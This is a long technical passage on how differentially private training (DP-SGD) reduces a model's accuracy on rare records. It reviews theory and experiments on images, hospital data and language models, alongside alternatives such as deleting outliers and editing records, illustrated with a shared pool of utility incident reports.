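The limit holds even for a weak form of privacy that protects only the labels, and only against someone who sees a single prediction from the model. So the managers couldn't avoid this loss by publishing the incident accounts and keeping only the correct responses private.

Above an epsilon of 2.3, the theorem allows a model to fit every singleton, so it proves little about private training with an epsilon of 8, a common choice. If only the labels needed protection, a simple method would lose almost no accuracy at an epsilon of 8. The managers could replace each correct response with a random wrong one 0.3% of the time, which would change about 150 of the 50,000 labels, and then train the model normally.

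DP-SGD protects the whole record, and for this method the two bell curves give a tighter limit than epsilon alone. Suppose a model would give a certain answer 10% of the time without the record. With the pool's original settings, training on the record can raise this to at most about 33%, although an epsilon of 3.5 alone would allow 100%. After 4,000 steps, when epsilon is about 8, the limit is about 65%, so DP-SGD would still leave at least a third of such singletons unfitted.

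### Why small groups lose more

The loss of accuracy also depends on how many records a group has. Feldman gives an example with ten possible labels and 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. In this example, including a record in the training data can raise the chance of labeling it correctly by at most 1/2, which is a mem score of 0.5. This limit reduces accuracy as much as label privacy with an epsilon of about 1.8.

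| Records | Subpopulations | Lowest possible error | Error added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.113 | 0.035 |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 0.107 | 0.031 |

If the first two rows are pooled, with 50,000 records from power plants and 10,000 from waterworks, the same limit on memorization reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the waterworks. Their incidents are just as varied, but with fewer records, more of their accuracy depends on kinds of incidents that appear only once. A group can also lose more accuracy because its incidents are more varied, as in the third row.

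Feldman suggests that developers could apply different privacy levels to different groups if the gain in accuracy justified the extra risk. In the pool, that would mean giving the waterworks weaker protection, even though small groups are often more exposed.

A differentially private model can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on rare cases. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, studied data with a few common subpopulations and a very large number of rare ones. For some datasets of this kind, a private method with an epsilon below 1.11 that makes no mistakes on any subpopulation seen more than once has an overall error below 2.5%. Its error on the rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher, so it gets at least half of those cases wrong.

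The theorem shows that such datasets exist but doesn't show that they are typical. The overall error can stay this low only if the rare subpopulations together make up a small share of the data. With a heavier tail, the mistakes would raise the average error more noticeably.

### What clipping and noise do inside a network

In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out how a simple neural network trained with DP-SGD comes to miss rare cases, something Feldman's theorem doesn't describe. In their model of the data, each example combines a feature shared by its whole class with random variation, whose patterns differ from class to class. The network can therefore recognize a class either by the shared feature or by patterns it has memorized from the variation.

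*Example: most records that call for the backup supply mention a falling flow rate, which is the shared feature. The plastic sheet, the time of day and the weather are part of the variation. A model that relies on the flow rate will miss a blocked intake whose flow meter was broken, unless it has memorized something else about such incidents.*

The paper calls an example long-tailed if its variation closely matches what a network trained without privacy has learned. The term therefore describes how unusual an example's details are and doesn't directly depend on the number of similar records.

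The proofs cover a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained. They assume that the network has far more capacity than it needs to fit the data, that each batch contains at least a fixed share of the training set, and that the network never assigns a probability of 1 to any label for a test example.

At each step, a training example pushes the network towards memorizing its own variation. The push is stronger if the network is still unsure of the example's label, and weaker in a larger training set. Clipping then multiplies the push by roughly

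C / (strength of the shared feature + strength of the variation)

Classes with more variation lose more to clipping. The added noise also disrupts what the network has learned of the example's pattern. Without privacy, training could continue until the network fitted its training data almost perfectly. With DP-SGD, the paper's bound on the training loss includes an error that remains however long training lasts and grows as epsilon shrinks.

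Clipping and noise also weaken the shared feature, but much less. Its strength grows in proportion to the number of examples in the class, while that of the memorized patterns grows only with the square root of that number. The shared feature lies in a single direction, so only noise in that direction can obscure it. The variation can extend over all d dimensions of the data, and its noise term grows with √d. In the paper's artificial data, d is 1,000, so √d is about 32.

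Without differential privacy, a more unusual example can be easier to classify because its pattern is more distinctive. This advantage disappears once the noise added for privacy is strong enough. Adding more unusual examples to the training set then no longer improves the paper's bound on the error for such cases.

These results are upper bounds on the error, and the bound for long-tailed examples rises faster with noise than the bound for all examples. This makes a larger accuracy loss on rare examples plausible but doesn't prove it, since the actual errors could be well below both bounds. The argument therefore also depends on the experiments.

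All the private networks in the experiments were trained with an epsilon of 8, a delta of 0.00001 and a clipping length of 1, for 20 passes through the data in batches of 256. The first tests used artificial data with five classes and 500 training examples. Without privacy, the network learned the shared feature and the variation about equally strongly. With DP-SGD, the network's match with the variation was much weaker and sometimes negative. Private networks were still nearly as accurate as possible when the shared feature was strong. When it was weak, ordinary networks could classify new examples by their variation, but private networks did badly however distinctive the variation was.

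Zhang and colleagues then trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs. Real images don't have a known shared feature, so the researchers ranked the test images of each class by how much each one added to the variation within the class, and treated the highest-ranked images as long-tailed. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images of both datasets, but private networks were clearly less accurate on the highest-ranked ones.

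This shows that the loss is uneven even at an epsilon of 8, where Feldman's theorem sets no limit, but it is weaker evidence that lost memorization is the cause. The ranking measures how unusual a test image is, not how many similar images the training set contains. A network that had simply learned less in its 20 passes might also do worst on unusual images. The batches in these tests contained only about 0.5% of the training images, so they also don't match the proofs' assumption about batch size well. To isolate the effect of memorization, the researchers could have removed the similar training images and checked whether ordinary networks then failed on the same test images.

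### Protecting several linked records

The guarantee covers the addition or removal of one record. When several people report the same stalled pump, hiding one report doesn't hide the incident. Differential privacy still gives such a group some protection, a property called *group privacy*, but the protection weakens with each linked record. Removing all k reports takes k steps, each of which can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, so the guarantee for the whole group has an epsilon k times as large.

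*Example: the pool's epsilon is 3.5 for one record and 10.5 for three reports of one stalled pump. Delta also grows, from 0.00001 to about 0.01.*

The same calculation explains why rare events become easier to learn as their records accumulate. Feldman notes that group privacy extends the theorem about singletons to kinds of incident with a few records. With ten equally likely responses and an epsilon of 1, a model can fit the label of a kind of incident with two records at most 74% of the time. With three records, the theorem no longer sets any limit. For learning, it doesn't matter whether the three records describe separate blocked intakes or the same one. But for privacy, three separate incidents at different operators each keep the original guarantee, while a single incident with three reports has a weaker one.

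Developers therefore have to define the unit before an epsilon means anything. For VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence, and sampling could put the same document into the training data up to seven times. In the technical report, repeated sequences count as separate units. By the multiplication rule, a sequence with seven copies would have an epsilon of 14 instead of 2.

Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together when it is clear which data belongs to whom. The pool's managers could treat each incident as one unit by grouping its reports before training and clipping their combined gradient. If they left a report out of its group, they would overstate the protection for that incident.

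An operator might want stronger protection, so that nobody can tell whether it contributed to the pool at all. Multiplying the per-record epsilon of 3.5 by an operator's 2,500 records gives an epsilon of 8,750, which is too large to offer any useful protection. The managers would have to clip each operator's combined contribution and add enough noise to hide it. The model could then learn little from any incident that only one operator had reported, even if that operator had reported it a hundred times.

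## How large is the measured cost of differential privacy on rare events?

The measured effect of differential privacy on rare events ranges from an accuracy loss of less than one percentage point to a complete failure to recognize a rare class. Losses are smallest when training starts from a strong public model and uses a very large dataset. With about 500 examples of a class, one private network lost 20 points of accuracy on it and another never recognized it. With 50 examples, a network failed to learn the class at any epsilon below 10. For singletons, the evidence is mostly theoretical.

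### The first measurements

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, made 8s rare in MNIST's training data by cutting them from 5,851 images to 500. They left about 6,000 images of each other digit and trained a small network for 60 passes with an epsilon of 6.23. The table compares the 8s with the 2s, two digits the network rarely confuses.

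| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping only | 93% | no figure |
| Noise only | 93% | no figure |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | 98% |

Clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s by four points, but together they lowered it by 20. Without clipping, the 8s' gradients were large enough to outweigh the noise. Without noise, clipped gradients could still adjust parts of the network that the other digits didn't affect. With both, the noise was about as large as the update, and a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. This fits the later theory of Zhang and colleagues, in which clipping and noise jointly weaken what a network learns from unusual examples. Longer training didn't close the gap, and larger batches narrowed it but also raised epsilon.

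When the researchers left only 50 images of the 8, the private network didn't learn the digit at any epsilon below 10, although 50 should have been enough by the earlier calculation for blocked intakes. With the settings above, one image's signal is at most about 0.66 times the noise, so 50 images could reach 33 times the noise. But that calculation assumes that every gradient has the maximum length and points in the same direction, which isn't true of the gradients from 50 differently drawn 8s. Ten reports of blocked intakes may therefore be far too few in practice, even though they were enough by the same calculation.

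The same pattern appeared in other tasks. A classifier of plants and animals was trained on 60,000 photographs with an epsilon of 4.67. On the large classes it nearly matched a classifier trained without differential privacy, but it did clearly worse on the small ones, the smallest of which had 1,119 images. Reptiles were an exception, since both classifiers recognized them well despite having relatively few images of them.

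In another test, networks judged whether tweets were positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private networks were almost perfect on the first group, but their accuracy dropped much more than the ordinary network's on the second. To speed up training, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had marked 90% of the tweets with a special emoji that indicated both the group and the right answer. The private networks evidently had trouble learning even this obvious clue from the about 900 African-American English tweets that contained it.

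*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an even wider gap, with a loss of 7 points on well-represented classes and 68 on an underrepresented one. On the Adult and Dutch datasets, the minority group did not always lose more. The paper suggests that the outcome also depends on the model, the private training method and how complex each group's data is.

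### Private prediction in hospitals

In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues tested private training on 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The first three rows of the table are for logistic regression, and the last is for a neural network first trained on public photographs. Epsilon is in brackets.

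| Prediction | No privacy | Very weak privacy | Strong privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.76 (350,000) | 0.60 (3.54) |
| Stay of more than three days | 0.69 | 0.66 (350,000) | 0.60 (3.54) |
| Start of a blood-pressure drug | 0.90 | 0.87 (16 million) | 0.77 (0.94) |
| 14 findings on chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.51 (174,000) | 0.49 (0.84) |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison between a rare outcome and a common one, because they share the same patients, type of model and epsilon. Deaths were rare, while long and short stays were about equally common. Private training removed about 69% of the model's advantage over guessing for deaths and 47% for long stays.

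The X-ray result is harder to interpret because the network did no better than guessing even at an epsilon of 174,000, which guarantees almost no privacy. A guarantee that weak can't by itself require such a loss, so the training method must be responsible for much of it. The 0.49 at an epsilon of 0.84 is therefore poor evidence of how much performance must be given up for privacy.

Suriyakumar and colleagues expected the private models to widen the gaps between Black and white patients and between men and women, but found little change. They attribute this to the models having become too inaccurate for any group to do well. They then estimated how much each group of training patients helped the predictions of death. Without privacy, the patients who had died helped most, although they were the minority. With strong privacy, their average influence fell from 2.28 to 0.04, and survivors became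 the most helpful group. Influence varied enormously between test patients, so these averages are only a rough guide, but they agree with the drop in AUC.

### Much smaller losses from better training

Berrada, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) later got very different results on chest X-rays. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, they took a network pretrained on 14 million public photographs and fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on two X-ray datasets.

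| Collection | No privacy | Epsilon of 8 | Epsilon of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (224,000 images) | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR (377,000 images) | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |

The best published models without privacy scored higher than any of these, with 0.930 on CheXpert and 0.840 on MIMIC-CXR. But a loss of less than one point at an epsilon of 8 is far smaller than the steep drop Suriyakumar and colleagues found.

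Berrada and colleagues also grouped patients by age, sex and race and compared each group's AUC with the overall AUC. Across 20 training runs, the gaps between the two were not systematically larger with differential privacy than without it. The results varied more for small groups, but the average change was close to zero for groups of all sizes.

This is good evidence that private training needn't harm small demographic groups, but such groups are not rare events. Fluid around the lungs looks much the same in patients from small and large groups, so a model can learn to detect it from everyone's X-rays. The pool's equivalent is a small operator whose pumps fail in the same ways as everyone else's. A blocked intake is different because the model can't learn what one looks like from any other group of records.

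In an experiment closer to that case, the same team trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, using about 4,500 images in each of the ten classes. Overall accuracy was 93% without privacy and 81% with an epsilon of 8. Cats were the hardest class, but the private network did about as well on them as an ordinary network whose training stopped at about 80% overall accuracy. Berrada and colleagues conclude that the unequal loss mostly reflects lower accuracy in general. But the pool's managers would have to compare the private network with a fully trained ordinary one, and the gap between classes was wider in the private network.

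The researchers then removed cat images from the training data. With a quarter to a half of them left, the private network still did about as well on cats as an ordinary network of similar overall accuracy. With a tenth left, about 500 images, it never labelled any image as a cat, though its overall accuracy was still about 75%. Cars are easier to recognize, but when the researchers removed car images instead, the private network again fell behind comparable ordinary networks only when a tenth remained.

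The DeepMind team and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov largely agree on small classes. Both found severe accuracy losses for classes with about 500 examples, although the MNIST network still classified 77% of 8s correctly because the digit is simple.

A single run can be misleading, however, because accuracy on each class varied widely across 50 private runs with all the cats included. In some runs, the network found only about 45% of the cats, though about 82% of the images it labelled as cats were cats. Averaging the network's parameters over training made the results much steadier.

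### What explains the different results?

Public pretraining may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Berrada and colleagues at DeepMind relied on it for their best results, but the species classifier and the failed X-ray network also started from networks trained on public photographs. Berrada and colleagues did, however, use a much larger collection than the standard ImageNet.

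Berrada and colleagues list four improvements, in order of importance. The first is using a network without batch normalization, which rescales each image using the others in its batch and so makes it impossible to clip each image's gradient separately. The second is using much larger batches, the third is tuning the noise multiplier carefully, and the fourth is averaging the parameters over training.

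Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used batches of 32 for the species photographs because larger ones wouldn't fit in memory, while the CheXpert batches had 4,096 images. By the earlier formula, one image's strongest possible signal was 0.21 times the noise in the species experiment and 1.1 times the noise on CheXpert. The difference comes partly from the higher epsilon and partly from using the privacy budget more efficiently.

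With small batches and little noise, the signal in the species experiment was only about 43% of μ, the distance between the two bell curves that describe the privacy guarantee. On CheXpert, it was about 72%. Using larger batches with more noise brings the signal closer to μ, but the signal from one record still can't exceed μ. Better training therefore helps a class with hundreds or thousands of examples far more than a class with only one.

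Differential privacy also makes training slower. Private fine-tuning on CheXpert with an epsilon of 8 took 42 hours on specialized chips, compared with about one hour without privacy.

### Why copying rare records costs privacy and weighting them doesn't

If the managers can't collect more rare records, they might copy the ones they have before private training. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* shows that this weakens the privacy guarantee because DP-SGD treats each copy as a separate record. Several reports of one incident weaken the guarantee in the same way.

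*Example: the managers put each singleton into the training data 20 times and train with an epsilon of 3.5. For the operator that filed the plastic-sheet report, the guarantee is now an epsilon of 70.*

SMOTE is worse because one real record can be a neighbour of many others and so affect many artificial records. In the paper's calculation, a nominal epsilon of 1 becomes 213 for data with 25 features and one artificial record per real one. This is a worst-case upper bound, which is the only kind of limit a privacy guarantee provides.

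Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warned that giving rare records extra weight would also break the guarantee. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* proves that the guarantee holds if the weight is part of the loss and the gradients are clipped afterwards, because clipping limits each record's gradient to length C whatever its weight. If a developer multiplied the gradient by the weight after clipping, the result could exceed C and the noise would no longer hide it. The proof takes the weights as given. If the developer calculated them from the number of records of each kind, adding a record would change the weights of other records, and the guarantee would have to cover that too.

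Applying weights before clipping keeps weighting safe but limits its benefit. In the earlier example, the plastic-sheet record had a gradient of length 10, which clipping shortened to 1. With a weight of 20, the gradient has length 200, and clipping still shortens it to 1. The managers could instead reduce the weight of routine failures to 1/20, which would shorten a typical routine gradient from 0.5 to 0.025. The plastic-sheet record's clipped gradient would then be 40 times as long as a routine one instead of twice as long. But its signal relative to the noise would be the same, so a singleton like this would be no easier to learn.

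A simple case in the same paper shows how quickly noise becomes a problem as a class shrinks. Suppose a classifier has to estimate the average of some measurement in a rare class with n₁ examples, each limited to a fixed range:

error from having few examples ∝ 1 / √n₁

error from privacy noise ∝ 1 / (n₁ × ε)

Going from 100 examples to one multiplies the first error by 10 and the second by 100. One record can shift the average of a small class much further than that of a large one, so hiding the record takes much more noise.

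The paper also compared four private methods on eight public datasets whose rare classes had roughly 30 to 390 examples, with epsilon between 0.05 and 5. The table gives each method's average rank among the four, where 1 is best. *Recall* is the share of rare cases that a model finds.

| Private method | Recall | Accuracy on the worse-off class |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, then an ordinary classifier | 2.26 | 1.45 |
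| Logistic regression | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Weighted logistic regression | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| Weighted neural network with DP-SGD | 3.70 | 3.37 |

Weighting slightly improved logistic regression on both measures. The best all-round method estimated the data's main statistics privately and then generated equal numbers of artificial records from each class. Generating more records from those statistics loses no additional privacy, so this method avoids the problem with copying. Its results were most stable on the two datasets that had the most rare examples. But it works only for tables with few columns, so the managers couldn't use it on written accounts. The neural network did badly, which is consistent with DP-SGD needing plenty of data. Ranks also don't show how accurate any of the methods was, so even the best of the four can miss most rare cases.

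Among demographic groups, Suleymanov and colleagues found in 2026 that private training left some with near-random accuracy, often underrepresented ones.

### Private language models

VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy from the start, with an epsilon of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its technical report, *VaultGemma*, shows the loss in performance by comparing the model with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without it, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019.

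| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | no figure |

The gap is largest for quiz questions, which depend on particular facts, and smallest for social situations. We would expect this if private training mainly prevents a model from learning facts that appear in few sequences. But VaultGemma uses the training recipe and data of the older Gemma 2, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

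In return, the developers detected no memorization in VaultGemma. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even allowing for differences of up to 10%. Earlier Gemma models trained without differential privacy all showed detectable memorization. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to sequences of fixed length, so a long document could extend over several sequences, each with its own guarantee.

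Private fine-tuning is closer to what the pool's managers would do. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles written after its original training data. They had the model write articles on some of the same topics and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. The table shows the average share of correct claims.

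| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with an epsilon of 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with an epsilon of 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Most of the AI topics didn't exist when the original model was trained, so it could learn about them only from the new articles. Ordinary fine-tuning added almost five points on AI, while private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 8 added nothing. On science, where the original model already had some background, private fine-tuning kept about a third of the gain. It also didn't significantly damage what the model had learned before.

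When the private models hadn't learned a fact, they often produced a false one instead of leaving it out. Human reviewers of the better AI articles found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims from the private model with an epsilon of 16. In a separate experiment varying how often facts appeared, a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. Under stricter privacy, even the highest frequencies tested weren't enough. The pool's model might therefore produce a fluent account of the wrong procedure for a blocked intake.

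The usual measure of a language model's quality, how well it predicts text, could fail to show this problem. The private models often predicted the text of the science articles better than the ordinary model did, but they wrote less accurate articles on the same topics.

Raising epsilon within the usual range may not help much. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for two models with about a billion parameters on AG (sorting news by topic) and MNLI (judging how two sentences relate).

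| Model and test | No privacy in fine-tuning | Epsilon of 3 | Epsilon of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, AG | 90.1% | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2, MNLI | 79.5% | 46.2% | 48.3% |
| VaultGemma, AG | 90.7% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| VaultGemma, MNLI | 59.9% | 36.3% | 37.7% |

MNLI has three possible answers, so the private VaultGemma was barely better than guessing. Raising epsilon from 3 to 8 recovered only one or two points in each case. Neither test focuses on rare events, so these are losses on ordinary examples. The small losses that Berrada and colleagues achieved on images don't carry over to every pretrained model and task.

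### Flagging an incident without recognizing it

The results so far concern recognizing a known kind of event, which a model needs to do before it can give the right response. A model could instead flag any unusual incident and leave the response to an engineer. To do that, it mainly has to learn what normal incidents look like, and the pool has thousands of those.

Some detectors learn to predict ordinary records and flag any record they predict badly. Memorization can make these detectors worse, and private training limits memorization.

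*Example: a detector flags every report with a loss above 2. Routine reports have a loss of about 1. An ordinary detector has memorized the plastic-sheet report, so the next blocked intake has a loss of only 1.5 and goes unnoticed. A private detector has learned almost nothing from that report. Routine reports now have a loss of 1.2, but the next blocked intake has a loss of 3 and the detector flags it.*

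The MNIST experiment offers some indirect support. After private training, the average gradient of the rare 8s was still about 110, compared with 11 for the common digits. But calculating those gradients requires the correct label, which a detector wouldn't have for a new incident, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were testing classification. Noise could also make a detector worse at predicting routine reports, causing more false alarms. The managers would have to measure both effects on incidents kept out of training.

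### Results by number of examples

The rows below come from different tasks, so they don't form a single curve. "No figure" marks a gap in the reported results.

| Examples of the rare kind | Case | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Facts in a single sequence, VaultGemma | no figure | generally not learned at an epsilon of 2, according to Sinha and McKenna; no accuracy figure |
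| Tens | 50 images of the digit 8 | no figure | not learned at any epsilon below 10 |
| Hundreds | 500 images of the digit 8 | 97% | 77% at an epsilon of 6.23 |
| Hundreds | About 500 images of cats | no figure | 0% at an epsilon of 8 |
| Thousands | Smallest species class, 1,119 images | no figure | clearly worse than without privacy at an epsilon of 4.67; no figure |
| Thousands | About 4,500 images in each CIFAR-10 class, average of all ten | 93% | 81% at an epsilon of 8 |

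## What protects rare records besides differential privacy?

The most useful alternatives are deleting details that the model doesn't need, such as names, and limiting who can query the model. Both reduce the exposure of a rare record without removing what the model can learn from it. Other methods delete the most exposed records or reduce their effect on training. These methods protect the plastic-sheet record by preventing the model from learning about blocked intakes.

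### Removing the most exposed records

If a few records carry most of the risk, deleting them might remove most of it. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 images and recorded how often LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, correctly determined whether each image had been used in training. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new networks on random halves of the rest, and attacked again.

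| CIFAR-10 images under attack | Training images identified at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 least exposed, before the deletion | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after the deletion | 0.6% |

The deletion should have made the attack 15 times less successful, but the improvement was only about 2.5-fold. Images that had been safe became about six times as easy to identify. The researchers call this the *privacy onion effect*, because removing one layer of outliers exposes another. They ruled out several simple explanations:

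- **Random error in the scores.** Two independent sets of 100,000 networks gave almost identical scores (r = 0.9998) and agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- **A smaller dataset.** Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Spare capacity.** The networks might have used the room freed by the deleted images to memorize others. But adding 5,000 unrelated images with random labels, which should have filled that room, did not protect the remaining images.
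- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after the researchers removed 5,275 near-copies from the dataset.

Deleting the images in 50 rounds of 100 didn't help either.

The best explanation is that an outlier partly protects the images most similar to it from the attack. For ten images that became much more exposed, the attack's accuracy rose from 71% to 90% after the full deletion. Deleting only the 25 most influential images for each one raised the accuracy to 82%. For ten random images, deleting 25 chosen images raised it only from 67% to 71%.

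*Example: the pool has three records of flooded cable ducts. The managers delete the most exposed one. Each of the other two now supplies half of what the model knows about flooded ducts instead of a third, so each is easier to detect. If the managers delete another, the last one becomes a singleton.*

Deletion also defeats the pool's purpose. If incidents follow the Zipf pattern, deleting 5,000 singletons would add about 4 percentage points to the model's error by Feldman's formula. On the image datasets, deletion reduced accuracy by at most two points. Some of the most exposed images had wrong labels, and deleting those removes nothing useful to a model. The managers should therefore look for misfiled records first, since correcting the valve leak's label would reduce its exposure and improve the model.

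The onion effect also matters when an operator leaves the pool and asks the managers to delete its records. Retraining the model without those records can expose similar records from the remaining operators. A privacy test is valid only for the exact set of records in the training data, so the managers would have to repeat it after every deletion.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same effect in a language model. They inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on it. They then deleted from the data every address the model produced in response to 25,000 prompts, and fine-tuned the original model again. The same prompts produced new addresses, and it took four rounds before they produced no more. Retraining on unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses,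 so chance doesn't explain the result. The newly exposed addresses had been close to extractable from the start.

Adding addresses to the training data also made existing ones more likely to leak. A model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57 of them, while one trained on all of them leaked 283. Addresses from the first tenth of the data became more than seven times as likely to leak. This doesn't contradict the finding that larger datasets usually reduce memorization of each record, because the surrounding text stayed the same. But an operator that adds many accounts with names in a standard format could expose names already in the pool.

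In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) remove outliers during private training instead of beforehand. Their method scores each record with the current model and skips those that look most like outliers. Because other records can affect a record's score only through the privately trained model, the formal guarantee stays the same. Standard tests, which plant a mislabelled or unfamiliar image and try to detect it, found almost no leakage, and accuracy barely fell. The researchers also checked whether skipping outliers exposed other images (the onion effect) and found none as exposed as the planted ones are under ordinary DP-SGD.

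They report only mild harm to minority groups if the groups are large enough or the filter skips few records. The plastic-sheet record is a group of one, so the filter would probably skip it, and the model would learn even less from it than under ordinary DP-SGD.

### Defences without a formal guarantee

Many proposed defences change how a model trains or what it outputs, without proving a limit on leakage. Their developers usually test them by attacking a whole dataset and reporting the average result. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, show that this average can hide severe leakage. They describe a program whose only output is whether one particular record was in the training data. It exposes that record completely, but in a test on 50,000 records, the attack's true-positive rate would exceed its false-positive rate by at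 most 0.002 percentage points.

Real models have a milder version of the same problem. The researchers measured LiRA's success on each image separately, using 20,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time, compared with about 4% for images overall.

Measuring every image this way takes too much computation for routine use. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 images that resembled the most exposed ones, chosen to suit each defence. They trained 64 networks with random selections of these images and measured the attack's success on the planted images alone. Networks trained with each of the five defences they tested were at least 88% accurate, and the attack found from two to more than 50 times as many planted images as random ones. The table shows three of the defences.

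| Defence | Idea | Planted images | Share identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELENA | The final model copies predictions from models that did not train on the image in question | Mislabelled images, some with a near-copy in the data | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised learning | The network learns most of what it knows without labels | Unfamiliar images | up to 65%, with access to the network's internal output |
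| Data-free distillation | The final model trains only on synthetic images | Mislabelled images | 72.2% |

Data-free distillation had looked like one of the safest of the five defenses in the average test. SELENA failed because a model can learn a wrong label from one image and pass it on when it classifies a near-copy. A second report of the same incident in the pool could have this effect.

For comparison, the researchers tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy and ignored its formal guarantee. At 91% accuracy, its epsilon was above 100 million, which guarantees nothing, but the defences with similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much. At 88% accuracy and an epsilon above 3,000, DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as the best of the five defences. Clipping and noise can evidently limit known attacks even when they are too weak to provide a useful formal guarantee.

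*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* suggests that defences without guarantees may be useful when accuracy is critical and developers would otherwise choose a large epsilon. A comparison by Aerni and colleagues weakens that case, because weak DP-SGD outperformed those defences in this situation. But they used a single dataset and didn't measure accuracy on rare images. DP-SGD also stopped giving reasonable protection at about 92% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues suggest that the last few percentage points may require memorizing rare images, as Feldman's theory predicts.

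A newer method did better than private training in its developers' tests. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the data in half, train a reference model on one half, and train the final model on the other. They add a penalty for every token to which the final model gives more probability than the reference does:

penalty = weight × max(0, log p_final − log p_reference − threshold)

Both models can learn what the two halves share, so the penalty falls mainly on details specific to one record. On student essays and medical cases, the method reduced memorization almost to the level of an untrained model, with little loss in prediction quality, while differential privacy eliminated most of the gains from fine-tuning. The method also worked on the rare favourite numbers in the job-applicant files, but those numbers were random, so the models lost nothing useful by forgetting them.

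*Example: the reference model has never seen a blocked intake and gives the right response a probability of 15%. With a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0, training stops pushing the final model towards that response once its own probability passes 15%. The penalty has blocked the lesson along with the private details.*

The managers could try to avoid this by applying the penalty to the words of the accounts and not to the responses. The final model would still train on only half of the records and never see about half of the singletons. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues haven't tested the method against attackers who adapt to it.

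### Editing the accounts

Editing can remove the details that identify a record and keep what the model needs to learn from it. The technician's name is the easiest detail to extract, and it can be deleted without reducing accuracy because the model doesn't need it to learn how to respond to a blocked intake. The same applies to dates, serial numbers and most site names. But deleting names doesn't hide the event. The table shows how the managers might make the plastic-sheet account more general, with invented numbers of matching records.

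| What the account says | Matching records in the pool | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A plastic sheet blocked the intake at a named site on a given date | 1 | The full lesson |
| A plastic sheet blocked the intake | 1 | The full lesson |
| Something cut off the water to a pump | 40 | Most of the lesson, if the other 39 needed the same response |
| A pump failed | Thousands | Nothing about blocked intakes |

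The second version still matches the newspaper story. The third hides the incident among 40 and may even help the model, which no longer has to learn that the plastic was irrelevant. But if half of the other incidents called for a shutdown, the missing detail mattered. An engineer would have to decide whether such details matter for each kind of incident. To check the result, the managers could train one model on the original accounts and another on the edited ones, then compare them on rare incidents that neither was trained on.

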